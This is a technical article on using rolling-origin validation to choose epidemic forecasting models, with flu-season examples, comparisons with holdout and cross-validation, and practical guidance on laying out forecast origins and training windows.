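# Rolling-origin validation for choosing epidemic forecasting models

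## Choosing a forecasting model, and how one period can mislead

Rolling-origin validation is a way of choosing between forecasting models by testing them on past dates. For each date in a series, a forecaster runs every model on only the data that existed at the time and scores its forecast against what then happened. The forecaster then averages each model's scores and uses the model with the best average for the next forecast. The method comes from general time-series forecasting, of weekly sales for example. It is harder to apply to epidemics because an epidemic grows, peaks and declines within a few months, and a model that forecasts one phase well can be the worst of those compared in another.

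### The task

A health agency planning beds and staff through a flu season might receive a count of new hospital admissions with influenza every week, and want a forecast each time for each of the next four weeks. It has several candidates, which may be different models or one model under different settings. It must choose one to produce the next forecast, and it can judge them only on past data.

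The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs FluSight, a forecast hub that collects flu forecasts from many teams in one format and scores them. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) reports 46 eligible forecasts from 36 modelling groups in the week of November 11, 2026. CDC combines them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. That week's ensemble predicted between 8,300 and 34,400 national admissions for the week ending November 28, a fourfold range two and a half weeks ahead. CDC warns that its ensembles, although among the most accurate forecasts in past seasons, may not reliably predict rapid changes.

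An ensemble reduces the problem of choosing a model, but someone still has to decide which models to include and how much weight to give each. A local health department, or a team deciding which of its own models to submit, usually needs just one model.

The candidates can be simple models. FluSight's baseline repeats the last observed count with a range of uncertainty around it, and many more elaborate models do worse. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23.

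### Origins, horizons and the jobs of past data

The forecast origin is the date from which a forecaster makes a forecast, and only data available by that date may go into it. Forecast hubs call it the reference date. The horizon is how far ahead of the origin the forecast looks. In the example data that come with hubverse, a set of shared formats and software for forecast hubs, a forecast with the reference date Saturday, December 17, 2022 and a horizon of one week concerns the week ending December 24. (Hubs also use a horizon of zero, for the week that ends on the reference date itself, because that week's count has not come in yet.)

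A phase is a stretch of an epidemic in which cases grow, peak or decline. Phases that are easy to mark on a finished curve are hard to recognise while they are happening.

Choosing a forecasting model uses past data in three ways. Training data are the observations used to estimate a model's parameters, such as the current weekly growth rate. Validation dates are the origins at which the forecaster scores the candidate models to choose one. Test dates are later origins that played no part in the choice, and the forecaster uses them to judge the chosen model. Separate test dates are needed because the chosen model's validation score reflects luck as well as skill, so it overstates how good the model is. With three flu seasons of weekly counts, an agency might choose a model using the first two and test it on the third.

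Usage varies. Svetunkov's *Rolling Origin*, a guide to a package for the programming language R, uses "test set" to mean the held-out data on which a forecaster picks the best model, which are validation data in the terms above.

### One origin or many

The simplest way to compare forecasting models is fixed-origin evaluation, which splits the series once. The forecaster fits each model to the data before a chosen date, then compares its forecasts for the following weeks with the observed values. For a single series, this gives only one forecast per model at each horizon. Svetunkov points out that an outlier or a sudden shift in level during those weeks can be enough to make a poor model score better than a more suitable one.

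Rolling-origin validation repeats the fixed-origin test at successive origins. In Svetunkov's example, the series has 25 observations and each forecast runs three steps ahead. The first origin is observation 15, so the forecaster fits the model to the first 15 values and forecasts values 16 to 18. The forecaster then moves the origin to 16, fits the model again, and continues until origin 22, where the forecasts reach the end of the series. This gives eight forecasts at each horizon, compared with one from the fixed origin.

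Real applications run much longer. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) used 133 weekly origins between March 2022 and September 2024. At each origin, it fitted every model to the preceding ten weeks and scored the forecasts one to four weeks ahead. This produced over 10,000 pairs of forecast and observation across regions, models and horizons, but neighbouring origins overlap so much that the pairs amount to far fewer independent tests.

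The standard early review of such testing is Tashman's *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000). Rolling origins were already known by then, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) traces a description of them to Armstrong and Grohman in 1972. Tashman complained that researchers had thought hard about which series and error measures to use but had never properly analysed how to run the test. For a single series, he recommended using rolling origins, re-estimating the model's coefficients as the origin moves, and testing on more than one period. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, still uses rolling origins and cites him on the need to test forecasts outside the data that produced them.

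### Three models and one epidemic

The choice of forecasting model can depend heavily on which part of an epidemic the forecaster tests on. In an invented example, an agency is choosing among three models. Model A repeats the last observed value. Model B extends the recent trend. Model C also extends the trend but damps it, so the forecast growth rate shrinks with each week ahead.

Lower scores are better, as with the weighted interval score (WIS) used by FluSight, which penalises wide prediction intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. We also assume that each score is a mean over so many origins that chance does not affect it.

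| Model | Growth | Peak | Decline | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeats the last value | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| B: extends the trend | 20 | 60 | 16 | 32 |
| C: damps the trend | 26 | 36 | 19 | 27 |

If the agency tests only while admissions are growing, it picks B, which has a penalty of 20, compared with 26 for C and 40 for A. If it tests only during the decline, it picks B again, by a smaller margin. If it tests only around the peak, it picks A, and B's penalty is twice A's. If it counted how many phases each model won, B would have two, A one and C none.

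The equal average reverses this. C has the lowest average, 27, without having won a phase, while B won two phases and has the highest, 32. Over the whole epidemic, an agency that chose B from a growth window would score 5 points (19%) worse than with C. Choosing A from a peak window would make the score 3 points (11%) worse.

The ranking reverses because B leads C by 6 points in growth and 3 in decline, 9 in all, but trails it by 24 at the peak. Counting wins ignores the size of these margins.

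Giving the phases equal weight is a choice, and other ways of averaging can favour another model. Whatever weights the agency prefers, it needs scores from every phase. A forecaster who always knew the current phase could do better than any of the three models alone by switching from B to A at the peak and back to B afterwards, for an average of 22. But forecasters working in real time don't have the finished curve that would show them the phase.

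### Why each model fails where it does

The pattern in the table comes from how the models use the last few counts. Suppose admissions were 800 last week and 1,000 this week, a rise of 25%. Model A forecasts 1,000 for every future week. Model B multiplies by 1.25 each week and reaches about 2,440 in week four. If model C's weekly growth rate is four fifths of the previous week's, admissions grow by 20%, then 16%, and so on, reaching about 1,730 in week four.

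If growth holds at 25%, B is right, C is about 710 admissions short and A is 1,440 short. But if admissions are near their peak and are back down to 850 four weeks later, A is too high by 150, C by about 880 and B by nearly 1,600. B fails at the peak because it keeps applying a growth rate that no longer holds, and the error compounds with the horizon. A does well there almost by accident, since the curve is flat near the peak and A's forecast is always flat.

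All three models have smaller errors in the decline. Suppose admissions have fallen from 1,250 to 1,000 in a week. B forecasts a further fall of a fifth every week, to about 410 in week four. If admissions do keep falling at that rate, B is right, C is too high because it forecasts a slowing fall, and A is higher still because it stays at 1,000. Admissions cannot drop below zero, so A can be at most 1,000 too high, but there is no such limit on how far too low it can be during growth. This is one reason for the narrow spread of errors in the decline column.

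Much the same has happened in real seasons. Redman and Mullany (2026), in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, report on a relative of model B that they submitted to FluSight in 2024–25. Their method fits a rule for how the series evolves to a recent window of data and runs the rule forward. For the first five weeks of the season, it beat both the last-value baseline and CMU-TimeSeries, historically one of the best FluSight models. It then overshot the peak from early January to late February, before beating the baseline again from March. The overshoot was large enough to raise its mean national WIS for the whole season to 8,745, compared with 7,210 for the baseline and 6,117 for CMU-TimeSeries. Comparing the three at the end of December would therefore have led a forecaster to choose the model with the worst score for the full season.

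CMU-TimeSeries roughly corresponds to model C. During the early rise it wrongly forecast a modest increase followed by a fall, but it still had the best WIS of the three over the season. The overshoot explains nearly all of the gap. When Redman and Mullany retrospectively capped their forecasts at the highest counts of the previous two seasons, their national WIS dropped to 6,276.

Their Canadian COVID-19 forecasts failed at the opposite turn, from falling to rising. The share of positive tests fell from about 20% to about 2% over the winter, and their model outperformed the others during that decline. When the share began to rise slowly in the spring, the model kept forecasting a decline, and its errors came to exceed those of the last-value baseline.

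Testing models only while an epidemic is growing can also mislead by making them look equally good. Mellor, Christie and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting influenza hospital admissions within English sub-regions using hierarchical generalised additive models*, compared three models on England's 2022–23 flu season: their own, which fits smooth trends to the country and its regions together; ARIMA, a standard model that predicts a series from its past values; and Prophet, a forecasting package from Facebook. The models scored about the same while admissions grew. Their scores diverged sharply at the peak in late December because ARIMA and Prophet kept forecasting increases. Over the whole season, the national interval scores were 57 for the smooth-trend model, 89.5 for ARIMA and 172 for Prophet. Mellor and colleagues had tuned their model on that season, which gave it an advantage, but that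 does not explain why ARIMA and Prophet failed to predict the decline.

A real counterpart of model C behaves similarly. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) presents a modification that lets an ARIMA model learn the shape of a peak. The modification improved forecasts around peaks in a simulated epidemic with two waves, but the parameter that controls it stayed at zero until growth in the first wave began to slow. A forecaster who compared the model with and without the modification before then would have found no difference.

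Trend models do not always do best during growth, nor flat ones at the peak. *Retrospective evaluation of short-term forecast performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* reports that in the 2022–23 mpox outbreak, a smooth-curve model did best on average error and WIS while cases rose. Models that build an outbreak out of several smaller overlapping ones did best on most measures at the peak and during the decline, and spatial-wave models did best once cases had settled at a low level. Across these studies, the ranking changes with the phase of the outbreak. Peaks also tend to be hard for all models to forecast. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, the national ensemble's flu scores worsened up to the late-December peak and recovered after it.

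### A small sample, and a sample of one phase

A single window has two faults, and they are easy to run together because one short window usually has both.

A single test period can mislead partly because it is a small sample. A handful of origins may include a week of odd reporting, and a model that happened to err in the right direction that week will score better than it would over a longer run. For example, England's 2022–23 peak seemed to fall between December 21 and 29, when, as Mellor and colleagues note, bank holidays had probably disturbed both reporting and the way hospitals triaged patients. More origins of the same kind reduce this error, and statistical methods can estimate how much of it remains.

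The other fault is that the window represents only one phase, and adding more origins from that phase doesn't fix this. By assumption, chance did not affect the figures in the three-model table, but the growth column still led to the wrong model. Adding growth weeks from twenty more regions would only make the agency more confident in B. Conversely, three origins, one in each phase, would represent the epidemic fairly but would be far too few to trust.

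Tashman wanted tests to guard against both problems. As *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* summarizes his requirements, a good test has enough forecasts at each horizon, and its error measures are insensitive to particular phases of business. Rolling the origin forward provides enough forecasts, but it meets the second requirement only if the origins cover all the phases. Using twelve consecutive weekly origins during one long rise is a proper rolling-origin validation, yet it would still lead the agency in the example to choose model B.

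FluSight's records give some idea of how well recent scores guide the choice of models. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared the hub's ensemble, a plain median of the submitted forecasts, with versions that weighted each model according to its WIS over the previous two, four or six weeks. In each of three seasons at least one weighted version beat the plain median, but it was not the same version each time. The weighted median with a six-week window had a national WIS 3% lower than the plain median's in 2022–23 and 9% lower in 2023–24, but 8% higher in 2024–25, a season with more than one peak and rapid changes in admissions. Frutos and colleagues tentatively suggest that the best models change during a season and that longer windows are slow to reflect this. With only three seasons of data, they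 consider the plain median possibly the better choice until one of the weighted versions proves consistent.

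## Rolling origins compared with a single holdout and with shuffled cross-validation

Rolling-origin validation is one way to estimate a model's forecast accuracy from past data. Machine learning researchers more often use cross-validation, which divides the data into groups and holds out each group in turn while training the model on the rest. Cross-validation makes fuller use of a short series than rolling origins do, which is useful because epidemic series are short. But it also trains models on data from after the weeks they have to forecast, which a real forecaster never has. Whether this makes the choice of model unreliable depends on the series, and epidemics are a difficult case.

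### Five ways to use 90 weeks of data

Suppose an agency wants to compare its candidate models on weekly counts from three 30-week flu seasons, 90 counts in all.

With a single holdout, the agency fits each candidate once, for example to the first 60 weeks, and scores it on the last 30. The agency has to assume that those 30 weeks resemble the future, and it doesn't learn how the candidates would have done earlier. In most of the studies below, a candidate keeps its fitted parameters throughout the holdout but receives each new count as an input, so it makes a new one-step forecast every week. This is easier for the candidates than fixed-origin evaluation, where every forecast starts from week 60.

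Repeated holdout uses several split dates drawn at random. For each date, the agency fits the candidate models to the stretch of data before it and scores them on the stretch after it. One odd test period then has less effect on the result. However, every training stretch has to be shorter than the full history, and the random draw may miss a peak.

Rolling-origin validation takes the split dates in order. If the agency starts at week 30 and moves one week at a time, it gets 60 origins for one-week-ahead forecasts and has to fit each candidate up to 60 times. Forecasts for the first season are never scored. The early origins also test the candidates on far less data than the agency has now, which puts models that need a long history at a disadvantage. The method assumes that average performance at past origins is a guide to performance at the next one, but it does not assume that the weeks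 are interchangeable.

Blocked cross-validation cuts the series into, say, ten blocks of nine consecutive weeks and holds out each block in turn. The agency gets a score for every week, and each fit uses 81 weeks. A common variant also drops a few weeks on either side of the held-out block to separate it from the training data. The method assumes that counts depend on earlier counts in the same way throughout the series. Otherwise it would make little sense to train on the third season and forecast the first.

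Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the weeks before dividing them into the ten groups. It uses the data just as fully, but most held-out weeks have their immediate neighbours in the training data. It therefore also requires a model's errors in neighbouring weeks to be unrelated.

Both kinds of cross-validation also need a model that can handle gaps in the training data. A regression on the last few counts can, because each row of its training data pairs one count with the counts before it, and the forecaster can leave rows out. Gaps are a difficulty for exponential smoothing and ARIMA models with moving-average terms, which compute each value from the unbroken series, and for mechanistic models that track how many people are still susceptible.

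### How well each method estimates future error

In much of the evidence, how the methods compare depends on whether the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and the way its values depend on earlier ones stay the same over time.

Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, found little wrong with cross-validation on stationary series. They set aside the end of each series, used the rest to estimate each model's error, and compared the estimate with the model's actual error on the part set aside. The actual errors were not consistently larger than the estimates, as they should have been if having neighbouring weeks in the training data made cross-validation too optimistic. The cross-validation estimates also varied less and had fewer outliers than those from a single final block.

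Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, objected that such comparisons had been unfair because cross-validation averages several error estimates, while a single holdout gives only one. They reran the simulations from a later study by Bergmeir's group, with 1,000 artificial stationary series of 200 values from each of three processes, and added methods that keep the time order but test on several periods. The single holdout again did poorly. Rolling the origin forward in blocks gave the most accurate estimates for the process where each value depends on the previous three, and blocked cross-validation was best for another process. At least part of cross-validation's advantage had come from averaging over several test periods, which rolling origins also do.

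The published version of the study, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2020), used 174 real series from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology. For each series, the researchers used 11 methods to estimate a model's error from the first 70% of the data, then compared the estimates with the error on the remaining 30%. On the 97 stationary series, blocked cross-validation had the best average rank. On the 77 non-stationary series, repeated holdout ranked first, followed by the blocked forms of cross-validation, and shuffled cross-validation ranked last.

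That result supports testing at many dates in time order, but it gives less support to rolling origins as most epidemic forecasters use them, because rolling the origin forward in large blocks gave better estimates than moving it one observation at a time. The rankings also varied widely from series to series, and they depend on which series the researchers collect. Shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank on stationary data in the 2019 version, which used 62 series, but was among the worst in the published version.

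Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, compared eight validation methods on artificial series in which he controlled the amount of drift. Each series had 10,000 values, and in one type, for example, the influence of past values on the next one drifted by about 10%. He ran 1,000 repetitions for each type. When nothing drifted, cross-validation had the smallest errors. As the drift grew, its errors grew fastest, and methods that keep the time order eventually had smaller errors. On daily prices of S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015, shuffled cross-validation was the worst method, and the gap between it and the time-ordered methods was around 10% of the estimated error.

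Schnaubelt attributes the pattern to a trade-off. Using more of the series makes an estimate less noisy, but when the process drifts, the older data reflect a relationship that no longer holds. With very strong drift, holding out a single final block gave the steadiest estimates.

That last result is hard to apply to an epidemic, because Schnaubelt's series mostly drift away from their past, whereas an epidemic moves through growth, peak and decline, and does so again the next season. Applying it would send the agency back to testing on the current phase alone, which is how it ended up with model B in the three-model example. The time-ordered methods had their clearest advantage when the changes were not periodic. For seasonal flu, it is therefore reasonable to consider a coarse kind of blocked cross-validation, which holds out one whole season at a time and trains on the others, including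 later ones. This tests every phase of every season. It would be much harder to defend for COVID-19 between 2020 and 2022, when new variants and vaccines made each wave different from the last.

### How well each method picks a model

An agency choosing a model needs to rank the candidates correctly, even if its estimates of their errors are inaccurate. Suppose two models have true errors of 10 and 12. A method that estimates them at 6 and 8 is far too optimistic but still picks the better model, while one that estimates them at 11.2 and 11 is close on both but picks the worse model.

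Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested this second ability on 3,111 real series, most of them daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. The 50 candidates were different settings of 11 learning algorithms. Ten validation methods each picked a candidate using the first 70% of a series. The researchers then checked which candidate did best at one-step forecasts on the last 30%, and how much larger the chosen model's error was (the loss). Results for the main methods are below. The losses are medians, with a correct pick counted as zero.

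| Method | Picked the best of 50 | Loss, all series | Loss, 371 shorter series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |
| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Rolling origin in blocks, training on all earlier data | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Rolling origin in blocks, training on the latest block only | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% |
| Blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Shuffled cross-validation | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |

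Every method failed to pick the best model at least 90% of the time, although picking at random would have found it only 2% of the time. The models they picked instead were nearly as accurate, and apart from the single holdout, the methods performed almost equally well. Even shuffling the dates, which had estimated error poorly, was only 0.04 percentage points behind the best method. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares conclude that breaking the time order is generally not a problem for selection, and that forecasters should avoid the single holdout unless they have a lot of data.

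These small losses are not a reliable guide to epidemics. Many of the 50 candidates were similar, so the second or tenth best was almost as good as the best. Epidemic models can differ much more, as Redman and Mullany's model and CMU-TimeSeries did in 2024–25. The losses were also several times larger on the "shorter" series in the table, and even those had between 500 and 1,000 observations. Five hundred weekly counts is nearly ten years of surveillance. For every method, losses varied widely across series and some were very large, so an agency with only one series could have a large loss even though the median is small.

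There is also reason to doubt that shuffling would be as harmless in an epidemic, because its optimistic bias would probably differ between models and could change their ranking. A model that repeats the last count has no parameters to fit for its central forecast, so it gains nothing from seeing later weeks, while a flexible model can use them to fit the shape of the particular wave on which the agency is testing it.

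### When shuffling the dates is valid

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed that ordinary cross-validation is valid for time series if the model is purely autoregressive and its errors are uncorrelated. A purely autoregressive model predicts each value only from a fixed number of earlier values.

Suppose a model predicts each week's count from the previous two. One row of training data has the counts from weeks 8 and 9 as inputs and the count from week 10 as the target. The next row has weeks 9 and 10 as inputs and week 11 as the target. The rows overlap, so they are not independent. But if two lags capture all the useful information in past counts, the remaining error in week 10 is unrelated to the error in week 11. Training on the row for week 11 then doesn't help the model predict the error in week 10, and the forecaster can shuffle the rows as in any other regression. If the model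 leaves out a lag that matters, errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, and a flexible model can learn part of the held-out error from the weeks around it.

Forecasters can check whether correlated errors make cross-validation unreliable. *CVar*, by Caceres and Hyndman, describes an R function that cross-validates an autoregressive model and then applies a Ljung–Box test for correlation between errors at different dates. Caceres and Hyndman warn that when the test finds correlation, the cross-validated errors may be too low and forecasters should not use them. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* provides a criterion for when ordinary cross-validation suits correlated data and a correction for when it does not.

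Epidemics make the condition hard to meet. Forecast errors come in runs, as when a trend model overshoots for weeks after a peak. The relationship between past and future counts also changes. Counts of 800 and then 1,000 can lead to 1,250 in the middle of a wave but to 1,050 near the top of it. No fixed set of lags captures this change fully, because it depends on how many people are still susceptible and on how they behave, which the counts don't measure directly.

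Four-week-ahead forecasts from consecutive weekly origins overlap by three weeks, so their errors are correlated even when the model is correct. If a holiday or a cold spell changes transmission during those weeks, both forecasts miss in the same direction.

Shuffling does the most harm at the peak. If weekly counts run 800, 1,000, 1,100, 1,050, 900 and the random draw holds out the week with 1,100, the rows for the next two weeks stay in the training data, so a flexible model can learn that this wave turned at about 1,100. Its forecast for the held-out week will look accurate, but at the real forecast origin, with 1,000 as the latest count, nobody could have known where the turn would come. The problem is worse with data from many regions whose epidemics peak together, because the random draw will usually leave some regions' peak weeks in the training data. Holding out whole blocks of dates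 for all regions at once removes most of this leak.

A Ljung–Box test may miss this correlation because it measures correlation over the whole series, and the dangerous stretch may be only five or six weeks out of 90.

### The objection that any holdout wastes data

Econometricians have a more basic objection to both rolling origins and single holdouts. At each origin, the forecaster estimates the model without the data reserved for scoring, and any data used only for estimation never contribute to the score. An information criterion avoids both losses because the forecaster fits each model once to the whole series, measures the fit, and subtracts a penalty for each parameter.

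Inoue and Kilian made this complaint more precise in *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* (2006). A selection rule is consistent if its probability of picking the best candidate approaches one as the data grow. They showed that a suitable information criterion is consistent under certain conditions. When models are chosen by simulated out-of-sample errors, however, the probability of picking one with too many parameters does not approach zero as the series gets longer.

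A result in Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Take a series that is pure noise around zero. One model always forecasts zero, which is correct. The other forecasts the average of all the values so far, so it estimates one useless parameter. The forecaster uses a share ρ of the series for the first estimate, rolls the origin through the rest and adds up the squared errors of each model. In a long series, the lead of the second model, in units of the noise variance, behaves like

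√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The length of the series does not appear in the formula. The last term is negative and favours the correct model, but the middle part is random and can outweigh it.

If the first estimate uses half the data, the formula gives the wrong model about a 21% chance of scoring better. That chance falls to about 8% if scoring starts after the first tenth of the data, and rises to about 35% if only the last tenth is scored. The Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty grows with the length of the series, would include the useless parameter about 3% of the time with 100 observations and less than 1% with 1,000.

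The objection is sound, but it applies more strongly to a short final holdout than to rolling origins. If an agency keeps its first origin early as data accumulate, ρ gets smaller each season, and so does the probability of picking the wrong model. A wrong pick also does little harm in this example, because the average of a long noisy series is close to zero anyway.

The main reply is that the process generating the data can change. Consistency means finding the one model that is best for that process. If the process changes, a model that fits the whole history well may not forecast well next month, and there may be no single best model to find. Schnaubelt's results with drifting series concern cross-validation, not information criteria, but they show the same weakness in methods that treat all dates as equivalent. Rolling origins at least measure each candidate's forecast accuracy during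 past changes in the process.

Epidemic forecasters also have a more practical reason to compare models by forecast scores instead of standard information criteria. Those criteria require comparable likelihoods, where a likelihood is the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed data. A hub's candidates may include mechanistic models, neural networks, ensembles and hand-adjusted forecasts, and some of these have no likelihood. All of them produce forecasts that the agency can score. An agency that cares about admissions four weeks ahead can score forecasts at that horizon, while the usual criteria reward a close fit to the data one step at a time.

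### The choice of where to split

Rolling-origin validation still requires an arbitrary choice of where scoring begins. Hansen and Timmermann studied this choice in tests of whether a larger regression model forecasts better than a simpler one contained in it. They asked what happens if a researcher tries many split points and reports the most favourable.

If a larger model adds one useless parameter, a test at the 5% level should wrongly find an improvement 5% of the time. When the researcher searches all splits between 10% and 90% of the sample, this false-positive rate rises to about 15%. Searching only splits between 80% and 90% still raises it above 10%. False positives tend to come from late splits, which leave a short evaluation period, whereas real improvements are easiest to detect with an early split and a long evaluation period. In applications to US stock returns and inflation,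 conclusions about a forecasting model could depend critically on where the sample was split.

This can happen without anyone searching deliberately. Hansen and Timmermann point out that researchers may try different splits on the same data, and that their collective experience then shapes which split the next researcher uses. They propose a test that accounts for the search. To keep the true error rate at 5%, a researcher who reports the best split would need a result that is significant in the ordinary test at about the 1% level or stricter.

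Their theory covers linear regressions with squared errors and a stable relationship, so the exact percentages do not apply to WIS comparisons of flu models. The incentive to search over splits is the same, though. In an epidemic, moving the first origin from November to January can remove the whole growth phase from the average. An agency protects itself by choosing an early first origin and fixing it before seeing any scores. Searching over splits with one pair of models is a separate problem from trying many models on the same dates, and a team can easily do both.

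### What a recent epidemic benchmark did

The comparisons of validation methods above date from 2012 to 2021 and used general collections of series or artificial data. Single-origin testing is still in use for epidemics, as *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. It compared 15 models on 40 assembled datasets, 21 of them on COVID-19 and the rest on dengue, influenza, measles and other diseases. For weekly data, the models forecast 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead.

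The paper describes its evaluation method inconsistently. It says that all models are tested under a "fixed-origin evaluation protocol", but a few paragraphs later it describes a "rolling-window evaluation scheme". The error formulas match the first description, because they add up the errors over the observations immediately after the training data and do not average over origins. The rolling window may refer to the models' input, since each model trains on successive windows of 24 observations to predict the next 12. If so, each dataset contributes one test window per horizon.

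A single window matters less for the benchmark's overall ranking than it would for one agency, because the benchmark averages over 40 datasets that end at different points in different epidemics. Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two models pretrained on large collections of other time series, had the lowest median errors at every horizon, and their lead over most of the other models was statistically significant.

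The results are much weaker evidence for choosing a model for one disease in one place. The dengue series for Taiwan stops in March 2016, months after the peak of the island's large 2015 outbreak. At the four-week horizon, TimesFM has a scaled error of 0.15 on this series, and the neural network N-BEATS has one of 4,175. If the test window is the end of the series, the gap shows which model better forecast cases once the outbreak was over. A health department could not use it to judge which model would have given better warning in the summer of 2015. In the COVID-19 series for Chile and Canada, the test periods contained so many zeros that one error measure became unstable at the longer horizons, so Panja and colleagues left it out there.

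Pretraining can also expose a model to future data, as shuffling dates does. TimesFM's training collection includes real-world series, and every dataset in the benchmark ends by May 2024. If the collection contains observations from after a test date, perhaps of the same epidemic in another country, the model has trained on future data even though the benchmark split each series correctly, and rolling the origin would not fix that. A forecaster considering such a model needs to know when its training data end, and can trust its scores only from later origins.

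## Laying out the forecast dates and the data

Rolling-origin validation is a short loop. The difficulties lie mostly in deciding which dates go into it and which data each forecast may use.

```
choose the candidates, the horizons (1 to 4 weeks) and the origins

for each origin t:
    data = everything published by t, as it stood on t
    for each candidate c:
        fit c to data
        forecast the weeks t+1 to t+4
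        store the forecasts under c, t and horizon

once the counts for all the forecast weeks are in:
    score every stored forecast
    average the scores of each candidate
    choose the candidate with the best average
```

Storing the forecasts lets the forecaster score them again later, with another measure or against corrected counts, without refitting the models. Every candidate model has to forecast from every origin, because one that is missing forecasts for the hard weeks will have a better average score than it should.

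### Choosing the origins

The agency with three 30-week flu seasons has 57 weekly origins, from week 30 to week 86, if it keeps the first season as minimum history and forecasts four weeks ahead. Svetunkov's R Project guide also describes continuing to the end of the series with shrinking horizons. That would add shorter forecasts from weeks 87 to 89, but the agency should then average each horizon separately, because those origins have no four-week forecasts.

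The candidate model that needs the most history determines the first origin for all of them. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) tested whether five extra data sources improved forecasts of US case rates. They started on June 9, 2020, the earliest date on which they could train every model. One source, a symptom survey, had begun only in early April, and a model using it needed about two months of data to cover three weeks of training examples, each with inputs from up to two weeks earlier and an outcome up to three weeks later. In a short epidemic, waiting that long can mean missing the whole growth phase, so it may be better to drop the model that needs the most history than to lose those origins.

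The simplest spacing matches the agency's own schedule, with weekly origins for weekly forecasts. Wider spacing saves computing time but leaves far fewer origins. In tidymodels' R tutorial *Modeling time series with tidy resampling*, a series of 309 monthly sales figures gives 58 origins when the origin moves by a month and six when it moves by a year. For the flu agency, an origin every four weeks would leave 15 of the 57, and a short peak could fall between two of them. Closer spacing adds less information than the number of extra origins suggests. McDonald and colleagues forecast from all 206 days from June 9 to December 31, but each forecast was of a seven-day average and shared most of its information with the one from the day before.

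More origins per season cannot replace more seasons, since a flu season usually has only one peak. Older seasons help only if their counts are comparable with current ones. Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, forecast hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. They chose their models on 27 weekly origins up to June 2021 and tested them on the following year, when both states stopped publishing case counts at weekends and on holidays. This filled the data with zeros, which had almost never occurred on the validation dates, and models that had done well in validation did much worse. Reich and colleagues then smoothed the input data and chose again, and they acknowledge that this broke the rule against returning to the validation stage after seeing test results.

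### The training window and refitting

At each origin, the forecaster can fit a model to all earlier data (an expanding window) or only to the most recent data (a sliding window). Reich and colleagues used an expanding window that always began on October 1, 2020. McDonald and colleagues used only the latest 21 days of data because the relationship between past and future cases might change.

Near the top of an epidemic wave, a sliding window of the last ten weeks can contain only growth, so a model fitted to it has no decline to learn from. An expanding window still includes last season's peak, but it also includes older data that may no longer apply, such as data from before a new variant. Neither window is right for all models, so the forecaster can treat the window as one of a model's settings. A trend model fitted to six weeks of data and the same model fitted to 12 weeks are then two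 separate candidates.

Refitting every model at every origin is the safest default but can require a lot of computation. The alternative is to keep the fitted parameters for several origins and update only the counts. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, compared schedules from constant retraining to none, using ten machine learning models on two large sets of retail sales. Retraining less often maintained accuracy and reduced computation.

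This carries over only in part because epidemic case counts, unlike shop sales, can double in three weeks and then collapse. A neural network trained on many seasons from many regions could probably go a season without retraining, but a trend model whose main parameter is the current growth rate could not. In either case, the validation should follow the retraining schedule that the agency will use. If a model keeps its parameters, they must come from data before the origin. Fitting a model once to the whole series and then rolling the origin through it doesn't test forecasting, because the model has already been fitted to the outcomes it forecasts.

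### Overlapping outcomes and the gap before the test dates

With weekly origins and a four-week horizon, each week's count serves as the outcome for four different forecasts. For Saturday origins in January 2026, the forecasts concern the weeks ending on these dates:

| Origin | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 3 | Jan 10 | Jan 17 | Jan 24 | Jan 31 |
| Jan 10 | Jan 17 | Jan 24 | Jan 31 | Feb 7 |
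| Jan 17 | Jan 24 | Jan 31 | Feb 7 | Feb 14 |
| Jan 24 | Jan 31 | Feb 7 | Feb 14 | Feb 21 |
| Jan 31 | Feb 7 | Feb 14 | Feb 21 | Feb 28 |

Neighbouring origins share three of their four outcomes, so their errors are correlated. Only origins at least four weeks apart share none. Overlap among the validation dates doesn't bias the average error.

Overlap does cause bias where validation dates meet test dates. Suppose January 3 is the last validation origin. The agency cannot finish scoring the forecasts from that date until it has the count for the week ending January 31, which first appears in the data on February 7, so that is the earliest possible test origin. If the agency started testing on January 10, it would be using a model choice that it could not yet have made. It would also score the chosen model partly on the weeks ending January 17, 24 and 31, which it had already used to choose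 that model.

Reich and colleagues left too small a gap between their validation and test dates. Their last validation origin was June 7, 2021, with forecasts running 28 days to July 5, but their first test origin was June 14. This probably made little difference, because only three of their 51 test origins share outcomes with the validation dates. The same overlap would have affected nearly a third of a ten-week test period.

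### Testing the whole procedure with nested origins

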